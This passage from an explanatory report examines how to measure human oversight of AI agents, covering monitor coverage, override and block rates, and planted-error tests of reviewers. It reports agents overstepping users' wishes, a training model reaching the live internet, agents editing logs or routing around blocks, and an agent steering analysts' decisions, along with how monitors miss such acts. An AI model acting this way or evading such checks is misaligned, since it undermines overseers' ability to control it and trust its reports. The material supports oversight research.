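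The claim covers one platform and excludes Anthropic's other internal platforms. It doesn't mean that a person looked at the activity, or that the monitor would recognise a harmful action. Agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and one in 47,000 was blocked, which comes to at least 21,000 blocks. This low rate could mean that individual agents rarely misbehave, which Infobae reports is Anthropic's view. It could also mean that the monitor misses most misbehaviour, and the block rate can't show which explanation is right.

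Inspecting every action separately can also miss their combined effect. Besides slow attempts, Arora's list in The Indian Express includes agents that coordinate with each other, edit their own logs, or use a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. He also argues that a monitor should flag an agent that is refused access and then tries another route. A block rate doesn't include what an agent does after being blocked. Anthropic designed its offline monitor partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

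The rows of the funnel use different units, so it is hard to calculate one stage as a share of another. Business Today reports that the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If it flags 100,000 a week, it must process 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month is about 230 million a week, which would mean only two to five decisions per transcript. That is very few for research and engineering work, so the two monitors may cover different sets of agents, or a transcript may record only a short piece of an agent's work. Readers would need to know which explanation is correct to compare the rows.

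On these figures, people see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, or one in every one to two million of all the transcripts the offline monitor processes. This doesn't include ordinary supervision by the researchers who set the agents their tasks, so human oversight at Anthropic certainly covers more than 50 cases a week. The 50 are also the highest-priority cases, and a good ranking could make them much more useful than 50 picked at random. Still, the reason the number is 50 matters, because a count of the serious cases the monitor found should rise when agents behave worse, while a limit set by how many cases staff have time to read could stay the same however badly the agents behave.

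### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI also claims full coverage, but with a different denominator. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company now monitors all evaluations of its frontier models, all their reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results), and internal use of its coding agent, Codex. This denominator includes training and testing, which a ratio for finished products would leave out.

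The monitoring has several layers. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to judge whether a person should step in. Most activity probably gets only the less intensive checks, so a claim that "all" activity is monitored likely describes the first layer. A coverage ratio for each layer would show how much activity is examined more closely.

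OpenAI has published some figures on delay. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to investigate while the run is still going, but the oversight came after the model had already gone online.

Two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to work inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated that 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents using models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was "eligible for monitoring". The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that they assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding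 it during their visit. The estimate therefore applies to an earlier version of the system and doesn't contradict the later claim to monitor everything in the listed categories.

"Eligible" is a weaker word than "monitored", because traffic that a monitor could inspect may still go uninspected. The range is also wide, with between about 6% and 25% of the traffic out of the monitor's reach. If researchers with access to internal code and documents couldn't narrow it further, a company's own single percentage deserves some caution too.

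### The oversight gap

A coverage ratio doesn't account for how much oversight an agent needs. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They developed the idea for companies that use AI to do AI research, but it applies equally to the invented retailer.

One definition of oversight is understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. A company's capacity for oversight includes its staff, their expertise and its monitoring tools. Capacity doesn't guarantee oversight, because a company can have a good monitoring tool and leave it off to save money.

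Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. If agents take over routine work, researchers may have more time to check it, although they may spend that time making models more capable instead. But agents can produce more work than people can read, their mistakes may be harder to spot, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to judge it.

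Although the gap is defined as a subtraction, nobody can currently calculate it, since the oversight needed and the oversight achieved have no common unit. People also disagree about how much safety is worth how much delay. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by looking at changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level. They propose 14 metrics, ten of which bear on oversight in some way. For companies that want to track how automation affects oversight, they recommend five:

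| Metric | What the company records | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | how AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and who oversaw it | staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | how much of it goes on checking AI output | time spent doesn't show how carefully people checked |
| Permission lists | what agents may do, and with what approval | practice may differ from the written policy |
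| Subversion incidents | attempts by AI systems to undermine the company's research | agents may evade detection |
| Oversight retrospectives | defects in AI output, sorted by the level of review it had | companies define defects and review differently |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three metrics the easiest to start with and the retrospectives the most work. In a retrospective, the company takes a random sample of agent output and records what review each item had, any defects, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before the output went into use. Retrospectives are probably worth the work because, of the five metrics, only they connect oversight to results. The other five metrics that bear on oversight include the number of researchers, tests for misaligned behaviour, and experiments in which an AI system tries to get sabotage past the company's monitoring.

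Most of these figures would be self-reported, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find them hard to verify. They suggest reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and its output also contains more defects, that is more worrying than either change alone.

At the invented retailer, the gap could widen without any change in coverage. If refunds of both sizes doubled and the same clerks approved all the large ones, coverage of refunds would still be 20%, but the clerks would have half as much time for each approval. If random checks also found that 1% of small refunds were wrong in March and 3% in June, the need for oversight would have grown, but the retailer could still truthfully report the same 98.4%.

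## Defining and reading override rates

A clerk looks at every large refund at the invented retailer before the money goes out, so coverage of those refunds is 100%. To describe what the clerks do when they look, the retailer can publish an override rate, which is the share of reviewed agent decisions that a human reviewer rejects, changes or reverses:

override rate = decisions overridden ÷ decisions reviewed

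Suppose the clerks override 40 of the 2,000 large refunds in a month, or 2%. The retailer may present this as evidence that its agent gets 98% of large refunds right, while a critic may see it as evidence that the clerks hardly read them. Even if the retailer counted carefully, the 2% is consistent with both explanations.

### What counts as an override

Companies publish several other numbers about people or software stepping in, and readers can easily mistake them for override rates.

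| Measure | What happens | Usually out of |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | a reviewer rejects, changes or reverses the agent's decision | decisions reviewed |
| Rejected permission requests | a user refuses when the agent asks to take a step | requests shown |
| Interruption rate | a person stops the agent before it has finished | the agent's working turns |
| Automatic block rate | software stops an action before it takes effect | actions the software checked |
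| Hand-off rate | the agent passes the matter to a person | cases or turns |
| Reversals on appeal | staff change an outcome after someone complains | appeals, or all decisions |

A rejected permission request comes closest to an override. But a permission request usually concerns one small step, such as running a command. The person answering is often the user who set the task, and they may refuse because they have changed their mind. Rejection rates also depend on what the agent asks people to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A rate that pooled the two would mostly reflect how many prompts the company showed for each plan.

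Hand-offs aren't overrides, because the agent leaves the decision to someone else. The invented retailer's agent passes 20,000 of its 100,000 monthly cases to staff, and counting those as overrides would make a cautious agent look like a bad one. Hand-offs still affect the override rate, because an agent that passes its most doubtful large refunds to staff leaves the clerks with easier cases to review.

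Appeals and review each catch mistakes that the other misses. The clerks see only the large refunds that the agent proposes. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, no clerk sees the case and the mistake can't enter the override rate, but the customer may well appeal. Hardly anyone appeals against a refund that was too generous. The retailer should therefore publish reversals on appeal separately and not add them to the 40.

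### Why the rate doesn't give the number of errors

The override rate depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its wrong decisions the reviewers catch (the detection rate), and how often the reviewers override a decision that was correct:

override rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × rate of wrongly overriding correct decisions

The first product covers the errors that reviewers catch, and the second covers the correct decisions they wrongly override. One published number can't determine three unknowns, so the invented retailer can report the same 2% override rate for very different months.

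| 2,000 large refunds at the invented retailer | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 40 (2%) | 400 (20%) |
| Wrong refunds that clerks catch | 36 (90% of the wrong ones) | 32 (8% of the wrong ones) |
| Correct refunds that clerks reverse | 4 (0.2% of the correct ones) | 8 (0.5% of the correct ones) |
| Total overrides | 40 (2%) | 40 (2%) |
| Wrong refunds that go out | 4 | 368 |

In case A the identity gives 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.002, and in case B it gives 0.20 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 0.005. Both come to 2%. If the wrong refunds average 300 euros, as large refunds do overall, the retailer pays out about 1,200 euros in wrong refunds in case A and about 110,000 euros in case B. If we know only that there were 40 overrides, the number of wrong refunds that got through could be anywhere from zero to 1,960.

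If the retailer knew the other two rates, it could work backwards to the error rate:

error rate = (override rate − wrongful override rate) ÷ (detection rate − wrongful override rate)

In case B this is (2% − 0.5%) ÷ (8% − 0.5%), or 20%. The formula fails when clerks override correct and wrong refunds equally often, because the denominator is then zero. This would happen if clerks rejected refunds at random, and the override rate would then contain no information about the agent's errors.

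#### Rises and falls

Suppose the rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Starting from case A, the agent could have got worse, with wrong refunds rising from 40 to about 84 while the clerks stayed as alert as before. Starting from case B, the retailer could have trained its clerks, who now catch 72 of the 400 wrong refunds instead of 32. The published figure rises by the same amount whether the agent has got worse or the clerks have improved.

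A fall is just as ambiguous. If the rate in case A dropped to 1%, the agent might have improved until only about 18 refunds were wrong. Or the clerks might have become tired and started catching 16 of the 40 wrong refunds instead of 36, in which case 24 wrong refunds would go out instead of four. (Counts of how often safety drivers take over from self-driving cars have a similar weakness.)

The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer is software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. It applies a fast filter, then looks more carefully at whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed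 6.6% of the overstepping ones. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overstepping ones.

As long as dangerous actions are rare, adding the second stage cuts the overall block rate by roughly nine-tenths. Someone who saw only the block rate might conclude that the agent had become much safer, even though its behaviour had not changed and the classifier was letting more dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, but the block rate would still fall sharply if the true figure were somewhat different.

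Human rejections of permission prompts in Claude Code also seem to have fallen, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of prompts, and in August that they approve 97%. It argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic made this argument while explaining why it was replacing the prompts with its classifier, so it had a reason to favour that explanation. Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different users, and readers can't tell from the rejection rate which explanation is right.

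### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, experienced users auto-approved and interrupted more often than new users. Auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40% by the 750th session, and interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

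As users come to trust an agent more, they also stop it more often, which Anthropic explains as a change in how they supervise it. A new user approves each action in advance and so seldom needs to stop Claude midway, while an experienced user lets it run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this account, some objections move from the count of refusals to the count of interruptions, because a user who would once have refused a command at the prompt now stops it after it has started.

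Anthropic gives two rival explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which would need more human input regardless of how people supervised them. Claude Code's default settings may also have produced part of the pattern, since at the time it asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting. New users therefore started by approving every action, whether or not they had chosen to work that way.

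A rough calculation suggests that the change of settings is unlikely to explain the whole rise in the interruption rate. It assumes that the rate depends only on whether a session used full auto-approve, and that sessions of both kinds had equally many turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of sessions, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. A gap that large is possible, but it seems more likely that harder tasks, or something else, contributed too. Anthropic could test this by publishing the interruption rate separately for the two kinds of session.

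The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to start about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily are probably more comfortable with it than the average new user, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect which users stay rather than what they learn with experience.

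Most interruptions aren't clearly corrections either. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 human interruptions by reason:

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

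The list covers only the common reasons, so its percentages don't add up to 100%. If the same mix held among experienced users, they would correct Claude or give it missing information in about 3% of turns, not 9%. A user who stops the agent because they already have what they need hasn't overridden it.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight, while Anthropic sees a sign of active monitoring. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the rate nearly doubled but users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns. Anthropic also presents a fall in human interventions among its own employees, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, as good news. That reading has some support, because Claude's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same months (by Claude's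 own classification). Anthropic published no matching success rate by level of experience for external users, so its favourable reading of their rising interruptions has less support.

It would now be hard to repeat the study and compare the results. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Far more new users will now run Claude without approving each action, many without having chosen to. The classifier also makes auto mode different from the full auto-approve in the February study, so a trend that combined the two would not measure the same thing throughout.

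### Blocks and interruptions at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar system called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the system's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to at least one interruption. "Interruption" here means that the system interrupts the user, whereas in the Claude Code study it means that the user interrupts the agent.

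The two Cursor figures are percentages of different things, so the 7% can't include the 4% or be compared with it. The 4% is out of the actions that reach the classifier. These are a small share of the agent's actions, because a list of permitted commands or a sandbox already covers many of the others. The 7% is out of chats, each of which may include many actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue, and only some blocks lead to a question for the user.

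How often that happens depends on how many reviewed actions a typical chat contains, which Gomes and McPeak don't report. If each reviewed action had an independent 4% chance of being blocked, a chat with ten of them would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one block (1 − 0.96^10). An interruption rate of 7% would then mean that the agent dealt with most blocks without the user. But if chats averaged fewer than two reviewed actions, the interruption rate would be about 7% if every block reached the user. Gomes and McPeak report that the agent can carry on in most blocked cases, and they are in a position to know, but readers can't confirm this from the two published rates.

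They also compare the 7%, which is a share of chats, with the roughly 40% of actions that some business customers had previously seen blocked. Because the units differ, the improvement can't be read as a fall from 40% to 7%. The 4% would be a closer comparison, although it too leaves out the actions that never reach the classifier. None of these percentages is a human override rate, since software does the blocking.

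### Doctors who override and clerks who don't

People have been overriding automated advice for decades. Hospital prescribing software, for example, warns doctors when a drug may be dangerous for a patient, such as because of an allergy or another medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them. A paper from January 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, still puts override rates as high as 90% or more.

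A rate of 90% could mean that doctors are careless or that the warnings are poor. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts (usually pharmacists or physicians) also checked samples of overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

The override rate is a poor predictor of the share of overrides that are appropriate. In two studies of outpatient care, doctors overrode most warnings, but reviewers judged most of the sampled overrides appropriate in only one. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug interactions, of which doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 providers who overrode warnings most. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined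 warnings about drugs that can be risky for people with weak kidneys. Doctors overrode 78.2% of these warnings, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate.

Irrelevant warnings explain part of the high override rates. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, but the researchers had chosen drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. A doctor who ignored all 382 would have been right more than 90% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant warnings. Only five of the 23 studies in the review examined whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five found an increase in harm.

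In Polish job centres, by contrast, early statistics suggested that clerks refused a scoring system's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. From 2014, the system used 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person to put them in one of three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. It was meant to be advisory.

If that figure measured accuracy, the system would be over 99% correct. But in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. The clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each decision, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. An earlier article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, adds that the rules made it hard to move a person to another category. After a Constitutional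 Court ruling and years of criticism, the government decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

The effort and risk involved in an override probably explain much of the contrast. A doctor could often get past a warning by giving a reason such as "will monitor", while a Polish clerk took a personal risk by disagreeing with the computer. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, likewise found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shape how well staff oversee it. Clerks at the invented retailer might override 2% of refunds because only 2% look wrong to them, or because their manager complains when refunds are slow.

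People also defer when nobody is pressing them to. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four decisions about method, each with two reasonable options. The researchers had told the agent to favour one option, chosen at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

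The option the agent favoured was chosen at random, so the 86% can't reflect good advice. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, says that analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against a preference they had already stated, compared with 6% when it agreed. More than half of those surveyed afterwards still thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

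The trial was small, and the analysts had little to lose by giving way because both options were defensible. They might have resisted a plain mistake more firmly. Still, the result is a strong reason not to count agreement as confirmation, especially when reviewers see the agent's answer first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of this deference to anchoring, people's tendency to agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

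### What to publish beside the rate

An override rate needs its two counts, so the invented retailer should publish "40 of 2,000 large refunds" and not only "2%". It should also state that the clerks see proposed payments but not refusals. It should split the 40 overrides by type, because correcting a refund from 300 euros to 290 and stopping a fraudulent payment each count as one override. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* asks for separate rates of edits and rejections, along with how long approvals take, what the screen shows about an action's consequences, and a quality check on a sample of reviews.

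The time and the screen matter because they limit what a reviewer can catch. If the clerks take a median of four seconds per refund, few people will believe that they checked the warehouse records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step. The retailer should also state whether clerks see the agent's decision before making their own, and whether they have speed targets.

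The detection rate is not enough on its own, because clerks could catch every wrong refund by rejecting all 2,000. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports both the share of overreaching actions that a system blocked and the share of required actions that went through, without merging them into one score. The equivalent for the retailer is to report the detection rate alongside the share of correct refunds that clerks reversed.

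The retailer can find out some of this with little work. A second reviewer can go through all 40 overrides and count how many were right, then check 100 of the 1,960 approved refunds, picked at random, without knowing which clerk approved them. In case B, about 19 of the 100 would be wrong, so one or two days' work would be enough to expose the problem. In case A, the sample would most likely contain no wrong refunds. That would be reassuring, but the retailer would have too few errors to estimate how many its clerks catch. To measure that, it would have to plant some known errors among the real cases.

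## Testing whether human review catches errors

To find out what share of errors its reviewers catch, an organisation has to plant errors, review a sample of approved decisions again, or wait to see how the decisions turn out. Its logs alone aren't enough, because they record which decisions reviewers rejected but not which of the approved ones were wrong.

### Planted errors

Suppose the invented retailer writes 100 wrong refund proposals and adds them to the clerks' queue over a month, alongside the 2,000 real large refunds. The payment system cancels all 100 afterwards, whatever the clerks decide. The clerks catch 60 of them, so the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%.

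The retailer can now return to the 40 overrides among its real refunds. Suppose a second reviewer finds that 36 of the 40 were correct. The clerks then caught 36 wrong refunds, which should be about 60% of all the wrong ones:

wrong refunds = 36 ÷ 0.60 = 60

wrong refunds that passed = 60 − 36 = 24

At the ends of the interval, the total is about 52 or 72, so between 16 and 36 wrong refunds passed review. This range does not account for chance variation in how many real errors the clerks caught that month. At an average of 300 euros, the estimated 24 missed errors would cost the retailer about 7,200 euros. The agent's error rate on large refunds is about 3%, compared with an override rate of 2%.

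The calculation holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose clerks caught 45 of the 50 planted refunds with the wrong amount, but only 15 of the 50 for goods that were never returned. The total is still 60. But if nearly all the agent's real errors were refunds for unreturned goods, the relevant detection rate would be 30%. There would then be about 120 wrong refunds, and 84 would get through instead of 24.

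The retailer can reduce this problem by modelling planted errors on mistakes found in appeals and earlier checks, and by publishing a detection rate for each kind. It still can't copy mistakes that nobody has found. Planting also raises the share of errors in the queue from 3% to about 7.6%, which may make clerks check more carefully than usual. Spreading the 100 planted errors over several months would make the test more realistic but slower.

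A small test can quickly expose bad review, but even a perfect score on one can't establish that review is nearly perfect. If clerks missed 3% of wrong refunds, they would still have nearly a 5% chance of catching all 100 planted ones (0.97^100). Catching all 100 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to about 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of planted errors, so lowering it to 0.1% would require reviewers to catch 3,000 planted errors without a miss.

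### Second review and follow-up

In a blind second review, an experienced colleague checks a random sample of approved refunds without knowing what the clerk decided. The retailer should mix in some rejected refunds, or the colleague will know that the clerk approved every case. This method uses the agent's real errors, so nobody has to guess how hard they are to spot.

The disadvantage is that few approved refunds are wrong. If 24 of the 1,960 are, a sample of 500 will contain about six. Finding six would suggest that between 11 and 51 wrong refunds passed, which puts the detection rate between about 41% and 77%. At five minutes a case, the retailer would spend about 42 hours to get a wider range than it got from 100 planted errors. Second reviewers also miss errors, especially if they use the same screen and had the same training as the clerks, so the retailer would overestimate its detection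 rate.

Follow-up of outcomes means comparing approved refunds with later records that show, for example, whether the parcel arrived or the bank reported fraud. This takes little work if the records already exist, but customers who received too much money seldom complain, so the retailer learns only the minimum number of errors. If it finds that clerks approved 15 bad refunds, the detection rate can be at most 36 ÷ (36 + 15), or 71%.

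| Method | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | writing realistic cases and keeping them out of real payments | they may be easier or harder to spot than real errors |
| Blind second review | skilled reviewers' time | the second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first |
| Follow-up of outcomes | weeks or months of waiting | some errors never show up in the records |

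I would expect most organisations to need planted errors for the estimate and a smaller second review to learn which errors to plant.

### Workload and time

A detection rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Clerks who do well on a quiet day may do worse in the week after a sale. Reviewing 2,000 refunds at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one full-time clerk. The retailer should spread planted errors across shifts and publish the number of cases per reviewer next to the result.

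Between tests, it can watch for signs that reviewers are paying less attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests several, including reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, reviews that take no longer when the case is more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for extra information. It also warns that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior just to score well on the measure. For example, a clerk who knows that the manager checks review times can leave a refund open on the screen without reading it.

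A detection rate also doesn't show whether reviewers caught errors in time to stop the action. Suppose the invented retailer moved its review of large refunds to after payment, and clerks still spotted 60 of 100 planted errors but could cancel only 20 of the transfers. The detection rate would still be 60%, but the clerks would have stopped only 20% of the faulty refunds. A test should therefore measure the full time from the agent's action to when the stop takes effect.

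### An experiment with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports what amounts to a planted-error test on programmers. Each of 36 participants used an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks and code that failed an automatic check because of a defect on two others. On the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

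They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%. Most of the failures came after some effort to check:

| Silent-defect tasks in which participants... | Tasks |
|---|---|
| did more than the compulsory check | 65 of 71 |
| checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| recognised the defect | 30 |
| fixed it | 26 |

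Participants fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code directly.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

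A company that logged only activity could report that reviewers made extra checks in 92% of these tasks, and readers would not learn that most of the defects survived. Asking reviewers how sure they were would have been little better, because in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the others. But some of the extra time was probably spent fixing the defect and testing the result after finding it. Requiring every reviewer to spend ten minutes might therefore help much less than the comparison suggests.

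After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback may have caused this improvement, but every participant received it, so practice may explain some of the change.

Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive. If it holds, the retailer shouldn't tell clerks about a missed planted error until the test is over, because this could make them unusually careful on the next few cases.

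The 39% applies to this study's tasks and participants, not to how well people review agents in general. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. The tasks were short, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low. Skill seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

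### Developers' shortcuts

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised agents in their own jobs. All 17 used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with them, reviewing the results and, rarely, watching them run. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

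When reviewing finished work, developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

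Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can examine everything an agent produces. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many errors developers miss when they use each shortcut. The developers also mostly gave agents small tasks, so the findings may not apply to the longer work that agents now do.

The interviews still help in designing a test, because each shortcut suggests an error to plant. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* exploited people's trust in passing tests. If the invented retailer's clerks rely on the agent's summary, some planted refunds should have a summary saying the parcel came back and a warehouse record showing it didn't.

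### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewers

An organisation ultimately wants to know how often the agent and its reviewers together get the right result. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for testing this. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The paper's authors are mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI developers.

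The tester first runs the agent on representative cases and marks the results. Using some of those cases, the tester chooses the cheapest rule for sending work to people that meets a reliability target. The tester then fixes the rule and tries it on cases that played no part in choosing it. The combination qualifies only if the lower confidence limit for its reliability meets the target, so an average just above the target isn't enough. In the simplest version, where a person either reviews the finished work or doesn't see it:

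reliability = share accepted without review × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Their rule sent an answer to review when the agent's stated confidence fell below a threshold. They used half the cases to choose the rule and the other half to test it.

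GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needed review of just 10.9% and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower limit of that estimate was 72.5%, below the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only when people reviewed every case.

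READY's output is a deployment profile. It reports:

- the rule for sending cases to people, and whether the combination qualified
- the reliability achieved, with its statistical confidence
- how much people must review, and the operating cost
- any risks specific to the work
- the kind of work, the version of the system and the assumptions behind the result.

A buyer would learn far more from this than from an accuracy score, but no clinicians reviewed the cases in the medical trial. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, so all their results depend on a number they didn't measure.

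They address this by reporting the minimum success rate that review would need for each system to qualify, which was about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. If the true rate were 80%, three of the 15 qualifying systems would no longer qualify.

A company could easily make its review look better by publishing the success rate (the share of cases that end correctly) instead of the detection rate (the share of errors caught). The invented retailer's clerks catch only 60% of wrong refunds, yet 98.6% of large refunds end correctly, because the agent got most of them right and the clerks left 1,936 of those unchanged. Detection matters much more in READY, which sends reviewers the agent's doubtful cases. If half of those cases were wrong, reviewers who corrected 60% of the errors and spoiled no right answers would have a success rate of 80%. A planted-error test, together with a count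 of right answers that reviewers spoil, could replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure.

### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic would rather ensure that people can step in than have rules require this. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic researchers' view that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, which was added because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. In this mode, the user reviews and approves the whole plan first and can still interrupt later.

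*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the opposing case. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that constant approvals wear people out, but they argue that people who hand over the work lose track of what the agent is doing and, over time, lose the skill to judge it. On this view, a stop button is of little use to them because they can't tell when to press it. The paper draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

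They propose that people explicitly verify consequential actions, review related actions in batches, and sometimes record their own decision before seeing the agent's. Employers would add breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI.

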